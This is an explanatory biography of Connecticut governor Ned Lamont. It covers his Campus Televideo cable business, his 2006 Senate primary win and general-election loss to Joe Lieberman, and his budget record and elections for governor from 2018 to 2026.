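# Ned Lamont: Cable-Television Entrepreneur and Governor of Connecticut

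## How did Lamont build his cable business, and what offices did he hold in Greenwich?

Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former cable-television entrepreneur, has been governor of Connecticut since 9 January 2019 and won a third term on 3 November 2026. Before becoming governor, he held only minor public offices, as a selectman and finance-board member in the town of Greenwich and as chair of a state council on pension investments. His main occupation until 2006 was running a company that brought television channels into college dormitories.

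### Exeter, Harvard and a Vermont weekly

Lamont came from a wealthy family. His great-grandfather, Thomas W. Lamont, chaired the bank J. P. Morgan & Co., and the family name is on a library at Harvard and a hall at Phillips Exeter Academy, the New Hampshire boarding school from which Lamont graduated in 1972. At Exeter he ran the student newspaper, taking over from a friend, Will Hunter. Hunter told Connecticut Public, the state's public broadcaster, that he had lost the job for publishing an editorial against the principal. Lamont printed a front-page story on how to dodge the draft and seems to have kept the job. Hunter thought the family's gifts to the school gave Lamont "a little bit of insulation".

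After earning a sociology degree from Harvard in 1976, Lamont went to work on the *Black River Tribune*, a small weekly in Ludlow, Vermont. Hunter says he started the paper himself, recruited Lamont and, because the pay was so low, offered him a bed in a farmhouse nicknamed "squalor." The Connecticut Office of the Governor, in *About Governor Ned Lamont*, is probably too generous in crediting Lamont with founding a newspaper in a town that had lost its largest employer. Hunter remembers him there in the summer of 1976. Lamont became editor in 1977 and, according to the blog Cool Justice (2006), left in 1978 for the Yale School of Management.

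The job involved attending town meetings and reporting on the Board of Selectmen, the small elected board that runs a New England town. Lamont has emphasized this experience in his campaigns. In *The Contender* (2006), a profile in the Yale student magazine The New Journal, he recalled coming away "with an appreciation for what a difference good government can make".

### A bank loan and a tip from MTV

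After earning an MBA from Yale in 1980, Lamont joined the cable operator Cablevision and managed its start-up in Fairfield County, the corner of Connecticut nearest New York City. Cable was spreading fast, and the new music channel MTV drove much of the demand. The fullest account of what Lamont did next is Dan Haar's *Ned Lamont's cable business launched with tip from MTV* (2018), a *Connecticut Post* article that draws on interviews with Lamont and an early employee.

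Lamont borrowed $250,000 from People's Bank in Stamford to buy a few private cable systems in Virginia and New York, which he remembered as "very small" and "beat-up". A private system serves one owner's property, such as an apartment complex, rather than a whole town as an ordinary cable company does. Lamont repaired the systems he bought and got them working, though he made his name with a later business.

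A contact at MTV told Lamont that Franklin Pierce College in New Hampshire was unhappy with its cable service. Lamont visited the college, where students were paying high prices. The college wanted MTV, as well as educational and international channels that its operator did not carry. Franklin Pierce became the first customer of Campus Televideo. Lamont then wrote to about two dozen other colleges and universities, and three signed up, including the University of Hartford.

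Three replies to about two dozen letters was a high rate for a company with only one campus as a customer, and it suggests that Franklin Pierce's complaint was common. A college could also sign for hundreds or thousands of rooms at once, so a small firm could grow without selling door to door.

Lamont founded Lamont Digital Systems in 1984, and Campus Televideo became its largest business, but many sources treat the two as one company. Next TV's *Cable Industry Vet Lamont Elected Connecticut Governor*, a trade report from 2018, describes them as a single company sold in 2015. An older biography on LittleSis, a database of influential people, describes Lamont Digital Systems as "now known as Campus Televideo". According to Haar, however, Lamont Digital was the holding company, the buyer in 2015 acquired Campus Televideo, and the Lamonts still owned Lamont Digital in 2018.

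Sources also disagree about when Campus Televideo was founded. The New Journal gives 1980, which leaves no time for Lamont to have worked at Cablevision first. Next TV's *Ops Face New Competition on Campus*, a trade report from the late 1990s, describes the company as ten years old, which would put its start in the later 1980s. Most other sources, including customers of the company, give 1984.

### Getting the channels into the dormitory

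Harmeling (2003) explains how this business worked in an MIT master's thesis, *The Effect of Technology on Cable Service to Large, Networked Communities*. Harmeling calls a firm like Campus Televideo an aggregator. It signs contracts with a range of program suppliers and satellite services so a college can choose among them. It installs dishes to receive the channels and connects them to a headend, the local facility that combines and distributes the programming. The signal then travels to the dormitories over the campus's own coaxial cable. At Connecticut College, a later customer, every residence hall room had a cable jack, and students paid nothing for the service.

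Colleges usually bought channels in bulk at a price based on the number of rooms, so the supplier received one payment instead of thousands of small ones. The supplier also had less to maintain, because it was usually responsible only for faults before the headend, and the college was responsible for those beyond it.

Lamont told Next TV that many schools wanted the complete job, from wiring and splicing to video and data, and that his company would finance and maintain the system. "The school has no upfront costs," he said. This was a strong pitch to a housing director because the college could drop its local cable operator without first finding the money to rewire its dormitories.

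The biggest contract in that report was with Pennsylvania State University, which dropped the local arm of Tele-Communications Inc. (TCI) and hired Campus Televideo to serve the 12,000 dormitory rooms on its main campus. Penn State's line-up included broadcast channels brought in by microwave from Pittsburgh and Philadelphia, Canadian and Middle Eastern channels, and services in Spanish and Chinese. Fred Fotis, the university's housing director, doubted that a commercial operator in central Pennsylvania could have handled such a selection. Students called the result "Fred TV". Indiana University of Pennsylvania had made a similar move after breaking with its operator, Adelphia, in 1994. It got 38 channels, including one in German and one showing films that the university rented locally.

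Ned Lamont's campaign later described this in *Meet Ned* as taking on "the telecom giants". That is fair for Penn State, where TCI, a very large company, lost the account. But Lamont also told Next TV that he could work with local operators, and he had submitted a joint bid with one at an eastern university. Under that bid, Campus Televideo would wire the old dormitories and the cable company would supply the channels.

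The incumbents could still compete. TCI kept the University of Pittsburgh on a bulk contract that suited both sides, and an operator in Tennessee was willing to tailor its channels to each school and accept a very thin margin. Aggregators also depended on their own suppliers. MIT chose Falls Earth Station, a rival of Campus Televideo, and when one of that firm's vendors filed for bankruptcy, students were warned that they might lose channels including CNN and ESPN.

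A cable company ordinarily needs a franchise, a local permit to run its wires along and under public streets. Campus systems generally did not need one, because the federal Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 exempted systems that served only commonly owned or managed multi-unit buildings and used no public right-of-way. A college qualified if its cables stayed on its own land. Running a cable across a town road could end the exemption, and Harmeling mentions street crossings as a known difficulty for private campus networks. Lamont could therefore start at Franklin Pierce with the college's consent, without applying for the franchise that a company serving the whole town would have needed.

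### How large the company grew

In the late 1990s, Next TV reported that Campus Televideo served 85 campuses and 100,000 students. By 2006, Haar writes, it had added more than 100 campuses, though it never had many more than 100 full-time employees. Ray York, an early employee who was still with the business in 2018, told Haar that Lamont "stayed pretty much out of the operational side" but kept in touch with the staff and knew their children's names. York also remembered the company as an early user of fiber-optic cable.

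Later figures are higher and less consistent. Next TV's *Lamont Loses, McMahon Wins*, from August 2010, reports 250 campuses. In Next TV's *CAMPUS TELEVIDEO LAUNCHES CTVstream*, the company described itself as serving more than 250 colleges and about 600,000 subscribers. Lamont's campaign claims more than 400 campuses and over a million students. Some of the gap may come from counting all enrolled students instead of only those who received the service, but that would not explain the campaign's much higher number of campuses.

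Lamont gave up the chief executive's job in 2006 to run for the U.S. Senate and stayed on as chairman until shortly before the sale. If the counts for 2006 and 2010 are at all comparable, much of the growth came after he had stopped running the company day to day.

### What the sale was worth

On 3 September 2015 Apogee (2015), a company in Austin, Texas, that ran internet networks for student housing, announced that it had bought Campus Televideo but gave no price. Lamont would not tell Haar the price either, but said he had started with $250,000 and "sold it for 100-plus times more".

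Taken literally, that means a price above $25 million. Lamont would have received only part of it, because he had sold more than half the equity to outside investors, though he remained the largest single owner. His share of a $25 million price would have been less than $12.5 million, before any debts or taxes. He may have made money earlier, when the investors came in, but the terms of that deal are not public.

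The multiple is also a poor measure of the investment's return, because it compares the final price with the first loan and leaves out any money the investors added later. Even ignoring that money, a hundredfold rise between 1984 and 2015 is about 16 percent a year, which is very good over three decades but less startling than "100-plus times". Lamont told Haar he was most pleased that he had negotiated for the employees to keep their jobs.

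Campus Televideo probably accounted for the smaller part of the family's wealth, as Haar suggested. Cool Justice credited the company with a fortune of as much as $300 million. In a 2006 federal campaign filing, Lamont reported a household net worth of between $90 million and $332 million, but much of it belonged to his wife, Ann, a venture capital investor, and he had also inherited money.

In 2005, Lamont's company salary was $546,000, about a fifth of his income, and his capital gains were $1.7 million, according to Haigh's Associated Press report, *Lamont Earned $2.8 Million In 2005, Tax Returns Show*. The figures exclude his wife's earnings because the couple filed separately that year.

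### The Gatehouse layoffs

The salary became a political problem because a venture failed. Lamont Digital had expanded into planned housing communities through Gatehouse Networks, which built private cable, telephone and data networks for them. By 2006 the housing market was starting to weaken and Gatehouse was struggling. Lamont Digital and its fellow investors sold the projects in pieces.

Senator Joe Lieberman, whom Lamont was challenging that year, accused him of laying off two-thirds of his staff, more than 75 people, while paying himself over $500,000. Dannel Malloy repeated the accusation in the 2010 primary for governor. That July, CT Mirror reported on a Malloy commercial that put the cut at "more than 70 percent" and called the pay "a huge salary". Joe Ganim, the mayor of Bridgeport, raised it again in 2018. The repetition adds little to the evidence because Malloy's commercials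 came from the same consulting firm that had worked for Lieberman.

In 2018 Lamont said that only a few executives had been laid off. "All the front-line guys kept their jobs," he told Haar, and many of them had moved to the companies that bought the networks. His spokeswoman gave a slightly different account in 2010, saying that he had given former employees outplacement packages and helped some of them become independent contractors, who still did work for Lamont Digital. His campaign manager called the charge false and said it had been "debunked four years ago", but that was an overstatement, since by Haar's account a *New York Times* article of August 2006 had left the question open.

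The salary is documented in the tax return. A large fall in the payroll is also hard to dispute. Lamont himself blamed many of the job losses on the sale of the residential systems, and a cut of 75 is about two-thirds of a staff of just over 100. It is unclear how many of those people were out of work and how many moved to a new employer with the network they had been running. The outplacement packages suggest that at least some had to look for jobs. Ganim asked for the company's records, which would probably have answered the question. York remembered the downsizing but would not discuss layoffs.

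### Greenwich and the pension council

In 1987, while the company was still young, Greenwich elected Lamont to his first local office, a seat on the three-member Board of Selectmen, which oversees the town's administration. He served one term, until 1989.

In 1990 Lamont ran for the state Senate in the 36th district as a Democrat and came third, with 7,278 votes, or 24.8 percent. William Nickerson, a Republican, won with 12,588. Emil Benvenuto, the incumbent, who had left the Republicans for a new group called A Connecticut Party, took 9,488. Lamont finished more than 5,000 votes behind Nickerson, even though the split between a Republican and a recent Republican might have helped a Democrat win.

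He later served three terms on the Board of Estimate and Taxation, the town's finance board, which prepares the budget and sets the property-tax rate. This was his closest experience to a governor's budget work before he took office in 2019, though on a far smaller scale.

His one state post was an appointed one, as chair of the State Investment Advisory Council for four years. The governor's office describes this as "overseeing a multibillion-dollar state pension fund", but the council's role is narrower than that suggests. The elected state treasurer runs the fund, which holds the pension money of Connecticut's teachers and state employees, while the council advises on investments and reviews policy.

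Lamont's business and town offices had not made him widely known outside Greenwich. When he began his campaign against Lieberman, 4 percent of Connecticut voters recognized his name. The Los Angeles Times described a political career that "began and ended with town politics in Greenwich" in *Lamont Went From Zero to Favorite in 7 Months*.

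## How did Lamont beat Joe Lieberman in the 2006 primary and lose to him in November?

Joe Lieberman was one of the best-known politicians in the country when Lamont set out to unseat him. Lieberman had run for vice president on Al Gore's ticket in 2000, and in 1994 he had won 67 percent of the vote, a record for a Connecticut Senate race. Lamont beat him in the August 2006 primary, when only Democrats could vote, and lost to him in November, when the electorate was four times as large.

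### Why Lieberman was vulnerable

Lieberman had voted for the resolution authorizing the Iraq War and kept defending the war after most of his constituents had turned against it. By June 2006, nearly two thirds of Connecticut voters in a Quinnipiac University survey opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kiss of Death?*. President George W. Bush had appeared to kiss Lieberman at the 2005 State of the Union address, and opponents built a parade float depicting the moment. *Netroots* (Cohen, 2008), a study of the Lamont campaign's use of the internet, counts the float as an important part of Lamont's primary upset.

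Democrats had other grievances against Lieberman. He had at first been open to a compromise on privatizing Social Security. He had supported federal intervention in the case of Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged Florida woman whose husband wanted her feeding tube removed. He had also joined a bipartisan group of senators that struck a deal over Bush's judicial nominees.

Lamont entered the race on 13 March and built his case on Lieberman's closeness to Bush. In a televised debate on 6 July he told Lieberman, "if you won't challenge President Bush and his failed agenda, I will." He attacked Lieberman's vote for what he called the "Bush–Cheney–Lieberman energy bill" of 2005. Lieberman was finishing his eighteenth year in the Senate, and Lamont used a clip from a 1988 debate in which Lieberman, then the challenger, said eighteen years was long enough for anyone to serve there.

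Lieberman replied that he was a "bread-and-butter Democrat" who voted with Senate Democrats 90 percent of the time, and that Lamont was applying a single-issue litmus test. He repeatedly asked, "Who is Ned Lamont?"

The 90 percent figure was a weaker defense than it sounds, because it counts a routine vote the same as a vote on a war, and Lamont was complaining about a small number of important votes. The litmus-test charge is only partly right. Polls reported by The Washington Times (2006) found that nearly 80 percent of primary voters opposed the war, yet Lieberman won 48 percent of the vote. Even if every supporter of the war voted for him, more than half of his voters opposed it. So at least a third of antiwar Democrats were willing to overlook the issue.

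### How a challenger gets on the ballot

Connecticut's parties endorse candidates at a state convention. A challenger who wins at least 15 percent of the delegates can force a primary, and one who falls short can still qualify by collecting signatures from party members. Only voters enrolled in a party may vote in its primary, so the Democratic primary excluded Republicans and the state's largest bloc, unaffiliated voters. Lieberman was popular with both groups.

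At the Democratic convention on 19 May, Lamont won 505 of 1,509 delegates, more than twice the 227 he needed. Lieberman's campaign manager, Sean Smith, called it a "free vote" in which delegates could show their displeasure without consequence, and predicted that they would return to Lieberman in the primary. But Lieberman's lead among likely primary voters in Quinnipiac's surveys fell from 46 points in early May to 15 in early June, and by late July Lamont was 13 points ahead.

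### What the bloggers did

Liberal bloggers were discussing the challenge before Lamont announced it. *Ned Lamont's Digital Constituency*, in The Nation, describes a January 2006 open letter in which Matt Stoller of the national blog MyDD weighed the risks. Stoller expected party elders to resist and worried that a defeat would let people dismiss the bloggers as "weirdos on the internet".

Staff members told Cohen that a story could spread from Connecticut bloggers to national blogs such as Daily Kos, which expanded on their posts, and then to newspaper reporters, who read the national blogs. Bloggers also filmed events and questioned politicians. In an effort they called "one simple question", they asked elected Democrats whether they would support whoever won the primary. Each promise left Lieberman with one fewer Democrat to rely on if he lost and ran anyway. Dannel Malloy, then mayor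 of Stamford and a candidate for governor, was the first to agree, in a chat on the blog My Left Nutmeg. The bloggers used his answer to press his rival, Mayor John DeStefano of New Haven, and the effort eventually reached Hillary Clinton.

Other supporters could use the campaign's website to write cards to friends and neighbors, which the campaign paid to print and mail. Lamont told ABC that early posts about where he would be speaking had brought him "not 25 people, but 125 people".

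Cohen's evidence is useful on how all this worked but weak on how many votes it won. It comes from four interviews, all with people on Lamont's side, and Cohen leaves measuring the effect to later research. One of the four, Melissa Ryan, also thought the race drew so many reporters partly because little else was happening in national politics that August. By contrast, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Lamont Wins, and the Breast-Beating Begins* (2006) quotes a post in which Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, celebrated the result as a triumph of "people-power."

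The blogs probably mattered most in the first months, when Lamont had no standing in the polls and needed crowds, volunteers and press attention. Their readers were already committed, and the blogs put off some other liberals. Jonathan Chait of The New Republic, who had his own complaints about Lieberman, wrote that he could not quite root for him to lose because the activists reminded him of those who had split the party in the late 1960s.

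### Lamont's own money

Lamont refused contributions from lobbyists and paid for most of the campaign himself, putting in more than $12.7 million by late October. But Lieberman outspent him for most of the primary campaign. By 19 July, Lieberman had spent $6.7 million and Lamont $3.8 million, according to Federal Election Commission reports.

Lamont had raised only $4.2 million from all sources by that date, so he contributed at least $8.5 million of his own money later. By the end of the year, Lamont had spent $20.6 million and Lieberman $19.1 million. Lamont's wealth let an unknown candidate advertise on television from the start, which small donations might not have covered, but he did not win the primary through sheer spending. His wealth also helped Lieberman a little, because a federal "millionaire rule" let the opponent of a self-funded candidate take larger donations, in this case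 up to $6,300 per person.

One of Lamont's commercials, made by the consultant Bill Hillsman, was a mock attack on Lamont. A narrator warned that he made bad coffee, sang karaoke badly and kept a messy desk. Lamont then asked Lieberman to stick to the issues and promise to support the winner of the primary.

### The petition and the vote on 8 August

Lieberman would not make that promise. On 3 July he announced that he would collect signatures to get on the November ballot. Cohen suggests that Lieberman would have preferred to keep this quiet until after the primary. But state law required him to submit 7,500 valid signatures the day after the primary, so he had to start collecting them while he was still seeking the Democratic nomination.

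An August update in the Crystal Ball, the University of Virginia election newsletter for which Seekins (2006) covered Connecticut, called this a "woeful political miscalculation" and said that a pledge to accept the result would probably have kept more than 5,000 of Lamont's voters with Lieberman, enough to reverse the outcome. A switch of 4,958 votes, about 3 percent of Lamont's total, would have been enough, but it is a guess that so many people voted for Lamont for this reason. Lieberman had lost most of his lead before he announced the petition, so the petition cannot explain why the race was close.

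Lamont won the primary by 146,404 votes to 136,490, or 51.8 percent to 48.2 percent, according to the official count in the State of Connecticut's *Party Primaries*. An early count that still circulates gives 146,587 to 136,468. His margin was smaller than the 6-point lead he held in the final Quinnipiac poll, as the polling blog Political Arithmetik noted in *CT Sen* (2006).

US Election Atlas' *2006 Connecticut Senatorial Primary* (2006) shows that Lamont did best in the northwest of the state, where he won the small town of Cornwall by 243 votes to 24. Lieberman was strongest in the old industrial towns along Route 8, such as Waterbury, Naugatuck and Ansonia. Voters split less neatly by ideology than the national coverage implied. In the exit poll analyzed by Political Arithmetik (2006), Lamont won only 62 percent of liberals but also 39 percent of moderates, without whom he would have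 lost.

### The website that crashed

On 7 August, the day before the primary, Lieberman's campaign website went down. His campaign called it "a coordinated attack by our political opponents" and asked for a criminal investigation. Lamont denied any involvement. His internet director, Tim Tagaris, blamed cheap hosting. Lieberman's campaign was paying $15 a month for hosting, while Lamont's was paying $1,500.

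In December 2006 the U.S. attorney's office and Richard Blumenthal, the state attorney general, cleared Lamont and his supporters. Neither office said what had gone wrong. The explanation came in April 2008, when The Advocate, a Stamford newspaper, obtained an FBI email through a freedom of information request. *Media that reported Lieberman's hacking charge…* (2008), by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, reproduces much of the newspaper's account.

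The FBI had found that the server for Lieberman's campaign site was "overutilized and misconfigured" and had found no evidence of an attack. On the night before the primary, Lieberman's staff kept exceeding a limit of 100 emails an hour. The system administrator mistook the failure for an attack, the campaign accused Lamont, and the news reports drew so many visitors to the site that they overwhelmed the server. Cohen, who had saved a copy of the site every week, found that it had gone down at least twice before.

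The FBI email is dated 25 October 2006, thirteen days before the general election. Around then, federal officials gave limited information to Lieberman's campaign and to Blumenthal, but the public learned nothing until after the vote. A Salon writer (2008) sarcastically predicted an apology from Lieberman "any minute now".

### A second election with different voters

Many states bar the loser of a primary from running in the general election, but Connecticut did not. Lieberman conceded the nomination on 8 August and vowed in the same speech to run as an "independent Democrat", the Washington Examiner's *'Pro-war, You Get the Door'* reported. His supporters had gathered the required signatures, and he ran on the line of a new party, Connecticut for Lieberman, which he never joined. Some New Haven Democrats argued that running on another party's ticket had ended his membership of theirs, but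 the local registrar rejected their complaint.

Senate Democratic leaders endorsed Lamont the next day. But Lieberman had promised to sit with the Democrats if he won, so a Democrat could vote for him without handing the seat to the Republicans.

The State of Connecticut's *Vote for United States Senator 2006* gives the result of 7 November:

| Candidate | Party line | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
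| Joe Lieberman | Connecticut for Lieberman | 564,095 | 49.7% |
| Ned Lamont | Democratic | 450,844 | 39.7% |
| Alan Schlesinger | Republican | 109,198 | 9.6% |

Lamont's vote tripled between August and November, while Lieberman's more than quadrupled. In the exit poll, Lieberman won 33 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of independents and 70 percent of Republicans. Those figures do not include the size of each group, but an electorate of 38 percent Democrats, 36 percent independents and 26 percent Republicans would closely match his total. On that assumption, Democrats supplied about 12.5 points of his 50, independents 19.4 and Republicans 18.2, so about three quarters of his support came from people who could not have voted in the Democratic primary.

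Lamont won the primary in Greenwich, his home town, by 2,505 votes to 1,163, but Lieberman won the town in November by 11,160 to 8,258. In Bridgeport, a heavily Democratic city, Lieberman narrowly won in August, but Lamont carried the city by 12,038 to 6,935 once he was the party's nominee. There were not enough places like Bridgeport, and Lieberman won all eight counties.

### Why Lamont lost in November

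*In Connecticut, CNN calls it for Lieberman* (Grieve, 2006), written on election night, attributed Lieberman's win to Republicans who had largely ignored their own candidate, Schlesinger. A former mayor of Derby, Schlesinger had gambled at a casino under a false name to avoid detection as a card counter, and two casinos had sued him over debts. The Republican governor, Jodi Rell, called on him to withdraw, but he stayed in the race and spent about $204,000, a hundredth of what Lamont spent.

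The race for secretary of the state, on the same ballot, suggests how much this mattered. The Republican candidate lost badly but still received 276,033 votes, according to the State of Connecticut's *Vote for Secretary of the State*, about 167,000 more than Schlesinger. If a Republican Senate candidate had done equally well and taken all the extra votes from Lieberman, Lamont would have won by more than 50,000. He would still have won if some had come from him, as long as at least 84 percent came from Lieberman. That is plausible, though many Republicans liked Lieberman's position on the war and might have preferred him even to a respectable Republican nominee.

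Lieberman's standing with independents was the other large obstacle. In September Seekins reported that they favored him by 50 percent to 36. Under the same assumed electorate as before, Lamont would have needed to cut Lieberman's share of independents from 54 percent to about 40 to draw level through that group alone. Cutting Lieberman's share of Democrats from 33 percent to about 20 would have had about the same effect. On election day the Democratic candidate for secretary of the state won 729,070 votes, over 278,000 more than Lamont, so many people who were willing to vote for a Democrat did not vote for him.

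Seekins thought Lamont needed to change his strategy, and Lamont's autumn campaign had trouble finding a message for these voters. One commercial called Lieberman a turncoat and suggested that viewers wear their coats inside out in protest, an appeal to party loyalty that meant little to unaffiliated voters. Lieberman replied with a commercial in which he erased the line between "Democrat" and "Republican" on a blackboard. Lamont also had to apologize after his campaign manager, Tom Swan, associated Waterbury with "forces of evil".

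Lieberman led nearly every poll from mid-August to the election, so Lamont did not lose a winning position. Lamont was at 41 percent soon after his primary victory and finished just below 40. A better autumn campaign might have narrowed the gap, but Lieberman's support among Republicans explains the defeat more convincingly. Lamont had little chance of winning over this large group of voters, and Schlesinger, the Republican nominee, could not hold them.

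### What he kept from the race

Lamont came out of the campaign known across the state and with a list of supporters he could still contact. In 2007 he relaunched his website and returned to My Left Nutmeg to answer readers' questions. Polls commissioned by Daily Kos showed him beating Lieberman in a rematch, but they are poor evidence of his standing because the site later accused the pollster, Research 2000, of fabricating its data.

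In the 2008 presidential race, Lamont first supported Chris Dodd, Connecticut's other senator. When Dodd dropped out, Lamont became a state co-chair of Barack Obama's campaign. Obama won the Connecticut primary, and some observers credited Lamont with turning out the voters he had brought together in 2006. No one seems to have measured this effect, but those voters had already won Lamont a Democratic primary.

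## How did Lamont become governor, and why did his vote grow?

Lamont first ran for governor in 2010. He led in most polls but lost the Democratic primary, with 43 percent of the vote, to Dannel Malloy, the former mayor of Stamford. Opposition to Lieberman and the Iraq War had united Lamont's voters in 2006, but he could use neither issue against Malloy, who also had the advantage of 14 years as a mayor. Malloy's commercials about the Gatehouse layoffs turned Lamont's business career, his main qualification, into a weakness.

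Lamont taught at Central Connecticut State University, which named him a distinguished professor of political science and philosophy. He did not run again until 2018. By then, having once opposed Malloy had become an advantage.

### The narrow win of 2018

Malloy did not seek a third term. His approval had fallen into the teens in some surveys as the state struggled with its budget, according to The Washington Times (2018), and Lamont kept some distance from him during the campaign. Lamont presented himself as a businessman from outside the state Capitol. He had run statewide twice before but had never held elected state office, and he carried no blame for the deficits.

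His primary opponent was Joe Ganim, who had won back the mayor's office in Bridgeport after serving seven years in prison for corruption. Lamont beat him by 172,024 votes to 39,913, or 81 percent to 19.

The Republican nominee, Bob Stefanowski, a former financial executive, was a harder opponent. He proposed to phase out the state income tax, which supplied about half of the state's general revenue. The plan was a simple promise to voters tired of tax increases, but Lamont could easily reply that the state already faced a large deficit and could not lose that much money without deep cuts or higher taxes elsewhere.

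Lamont beat Stefanowski by 694,510 votes to 650,138, or 49.4 percent to 46.2. Oz Griebel, a former Republican running as an independent, took 54,741 votes, more than Lamont's margin. Griebel probably did not change the outcome, though some people called him a spoiler. If all his supporters had voted for either Lamont or Stefanowski instead, Stefanowski would have needed more than 90 percent of them to win.

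The result was weak for a good Democratic year. The election was the first midterm of Donald Trump's presidency, and Democrats gained 12 seats in the state House. Malloy's record probably drove some voters away from Lamont but not from other Democrats.

### Tolls and a bad first year

Lamont took office facing a projected two-year deficit of more than $3 billion. His first budget sought more than $2.5 billion in additional revenue, partly by extending the sales tax to more services, according to BloombergQuint's *Democrats In the Home of Hedge Funds Are Divided Over Tax Plans*. He would not raise income tax rates on the rich.

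Josh Elliott, a state representative from Hamden who had founded the House's progressive caucus, objected at once. In a radio interview, which Bass reported in *State Dems Split On Taxing The 1%* (2019), Elliott called for higher income taxes on the very wealthy and opposed Lamont's proposed taxes on sugary drinks and e-cigarettes. But he praised Lamont's openness and agreed with him on raising the minimum wage and creating paid medical leave. Elliott made much the same case against Lamont in a primary seven years later.

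Highway tolls hurt Lamont more. As a candidate he had said he would charge only trucks, but in February 2019 he proposed tolls for cars as well, to raise about $800 million a year for roads, bridges and railways. The plan was defensible, since drivers from other states would have paid a good part of the cost and Connecticut's neighbors already charged tolls. But many voters thought he had broken a promise, and Democratic legislators from competitive districts did not want to vote for the plan.

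Lamont cut the plan back to fewer tolls and then to trucks only. He still could not get a vote on it, and he gave up in February 2020. By then he had spent a year defending an unpopular idea that had raised no new money. In late 2019 the polling firm Morning Consult had put his approval at 32 percent.

### The pandemic

Covid-19 reached Connecticut a few weeks after Lamont dropped the tolls. He closed schools and businesses by executive order, coordinated restrictions with the governors of New York and New Jersey, and began reopening in May. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 65 percent of voters approved of his work as governor.

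The two pollsters used different methods, so the 33-point gap is only a rough measure of the change. Governors of both parties also became more popular that spring, as people rallied behind whoever was in charge. Connecticut's early record was not especially good, since the virus killed thousands of people there in the first wave, well over half of them in nursing homes.

Lamont's approval rating held up better than those of many other governors. Morning Consult had him at 63 percent in October 2025, long after the pandemic emergency. Voters also remembered the pandemic. When Lauren Gray, his campaign's communications director, explained his 2026 primary win to News 12, a regional television network, she quoted a supporter's message, "You were with us through Covid."

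### Who fixed the budget?

Lamont has campaigned on the state's finances more than on anything else. CT Mirror reported that when he opened his third campaign in November 2025, he presented himself as a governor who had revived a failing state and stabilized its budget. The state did go from deficits to a long run of surpluses while he was governor, but much of what produced the surpluses was in place before he took office.

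In 2017, when the legislature was almost evenly split, the two parties together passed a budget with new limits on spending, borrowing and the use of unpredictable revenue. People in Connecticut call these rules the guardrails. The most important is the volatility cap. Income tax from wages changes slowly, but the large sums wealthy residents pay on capital gains and other investment income can rise or fall sharply from one year to the next. The cap limits how much of this investment tax revenue the state may spend. Anything above the limit goes into the rainy day fund, the state's budget reserve. Once the reserve is full, the extra money pays down pension debt.

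The fund grew from about $213 million in mid-2017 to nearly $1.2 billion a year later, six months before Lamont took office, and to about $3 billion by mid-2020. Roughly a third of that growth came before he became governor, and the same rule was responsible for much of the rest.

Federal aid then helped Lamont avoid the tax increases and service cuts that had followed earlier recessions. In December 2020 the state expected a huge deficit because of the pandemic, and Sean Scanlon, the new co-chair of the legislature's finance committee, told CT Mirror that he did not believe Washington would solve all of Connecticut's problems. Three months later Congress passed the American Rescue Plan, which gave the state government about $2.8 billion, almost as much as its rainy day fund held.

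But federal money does not explain the whole turnaround, because it had run out by late 2024 and the surpluses continued. Strong markets matter more over the full period. In the *Governor Lamont Fiscal Year 2026 2027 Biennial Budget Address*, Lamont said that the state should have paid down $10 billion in pension debt by the end of the year. That is more than three times the Rescue Plan grant, and much of the $10 billion came from investment income through the volatility cap.

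The credit can't be divided neatly between the markets and the 2017 rules, because the markets produced the money and the legislature would probably have spent more of it without the rules. Lamont's contribution was mostly restraint. He kept the rules when his party had majorities large enough to discard them. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that he wanted to keep them for his second term, and in 2023 he signed a law extending them. This was an achievement, given how often earlier governors and legislatures had spent their windfalls, but it was smaller than his campaign's claim that he inherited a crisis and fixed it, since the repair had begun before he took office.

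### Tax cuts, some of them temporary

Surpluses let Lamont cut taxes before the 2022 election. His campaign's *On the Issues* page lists a gas tax holiday, a cap on the property tax on cars, and a rebate of up to $750 for families with children.

The rebate was a compromise. Scanlon had wanted an annual credit of $600 per child, up to $1,800 per household. Lamont and the legislature agreed on a single payment of $250 per child with a limit of $750, Connecticut Public (2023) reported. By the campaign's own count, the rebate supported nearly 370,000 children, which puts its cost at no more than about $92 million. Connecticut Voices for Children, a New Haven policy group, had earlier published options for a child credit worth between $380 million and $590 million a year. Lamont's version was far cheaper and added no permanent expense to the budget, but it gave poor families no help the next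 year.

In 2023, Lamont signed a law that permanently lowered the two bottom income tax rates and raised the state's tax credit for low-paid workers. The law excluded the highest earners from the benefit of the lower rates. Lamont called it "the largest income tax cut in state history" in his office's *Statements on November 2025 Consensus Revenue Forecast* (2025).

### The 2022 rematch

Stefanowski ran again in 2022. He argued that Connecticut had become unaffordable and that Lamont was holding back money the state should return to taxpayers. He also attacked Lamont over crime and over possible conflicts of interest involving his wife's investments. Lamont ran on the surpluses, the tax cuts and his handling of the pandemic. He also promised to protect abortion rights, which became a larger issue after the U.S. Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* that June.

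Lamont won by 710,186 votes to 546,209, or 56.0 percent to 43.0. Connecticut Election History's *General Election* lists 2,865 of his votes on the line of the party that Griebel had founded, which endorsed Lamont this time.

Connecticut Public reported that Lamont carried both the poor cities that usually vote Democratic and the rich suburbs of Fairfield County. Darien had not voted for a Democratic governor since 1912, and New Canaan had not since 1882. Many residents of these towns would have paid more under the tax increases he had refused to support. Many had also turned away from the Republican Party under Trump, so Lamont's tax policy does not fully explain his support there.

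Lamont far outspent Stefanowski. Filings with the State Elections Enforcement Commission show that Lamont's campaign raised $25.5 million and spent $26.1 million, or about $37 for each vote he received, while Stefanowski's spent $14.5 million, or about $27 per vote. Lamont supplied most of his campaign's money himself, as he had in 2018. The advantage surely helped, though he had also spent heavily in 2010 and lost.

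The three elections for governor that he won look like this:

| Year | Lamont's votes | Share | Republican | Republican's votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 694,510 | 49.4% | Bob Stefanowski | 650,138 | 46.2% |
| 2022 | 710,186 | 56.0% | Bob Stefanowski | 546,209 | 43.0% |
| 2026 | 772,250 | 59.6% | Ryan Fazio | 524,233 | 40.4% |

Between 2018 and 2022, Lamont gained fewer than 16,000 votes, while Stefanowski lost almost 104,000. Turnout fell from 65 to 58 percent, and independent and minor-party candidates also lost votes. Lamont's share therefore rose mostly because fewer people voted for his opponents. Some of Stefanowski's earlier supporters must have stayed home, and the results in Darien and New Canaan suggest that others switched.

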